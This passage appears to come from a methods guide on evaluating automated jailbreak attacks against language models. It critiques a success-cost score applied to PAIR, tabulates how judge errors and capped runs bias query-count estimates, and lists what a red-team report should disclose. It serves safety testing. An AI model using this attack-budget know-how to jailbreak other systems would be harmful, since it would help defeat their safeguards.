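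Other measures combine success and cost in a single score. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give each success a score of

$$1 - 0.2\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of target queries after the first and $N$ is the maximum. They state clearly which calls count, but the score can hide what happened. For PAIR, it is exactly 80 percent of the ordinary success rate on all three models, for example 48 instead of 60 percent. Every success therefore received the full penalty, and the score shows nothing about how early the successes came. A curve of success against budget would have shown it without a penalty that somebody has to choose.

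### Which way the errors go

Before adding a safety margin, the tester should know in which direction each likely error pushes the estimate.

| Source of error | Estimated number of queries |
|---|---|
| The pilot average hides prompts that rarely improve | too low |
| The judge raises false alarms | too low |
| The judge misses real failures | too high |
| The analyst treats runs that reached the cap as successes at the cap | too low |
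| The total leaves out queries spent on designing or tuning the attack | too low |
| Parents have their grades partly by luck | too high |
| The attacker model is weaker than the one an outsider would use | too high for that outsider |
| The tester faces no bans, but the outsider does | too low for that outsider |

An estimate that is too low can leave the tester with too small a budget, while one that is too high makes the model look safer than it is.

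### What to report

A report on this test should contain:

- the definition of a failure, the judge and its version, and how many flagged outputs turned out to be false alarms;
- the success rate at every budget up to the cap, with the number of requests and runs behind the curve;
- the number of censored runs, the cap for each, and whether it ended at the cap, with a ban or through a technical error;
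- the mutation operator, including the attacker model and its version, how much of the log it sees, and when the search restarts;
- the feedback that guides the search, such as grades, text or token probabilities, and whether the parent keeps its stored score;
- the target's version, sampling settings and filters, the dates of the run, and any exemption from rate limits or bans;
- separate totals for target queries, attacker calls and judge calls, including the pilot and any tuning;
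- successes and tries for each grade, such as 4 in 400 or 0 in 200, so that readers can calculate the uncertainty themselves;
- the assumptions that the tester checked, such as equal chances among grade-3 prompts or an unchanged target, with the results, and those that nobody checked.
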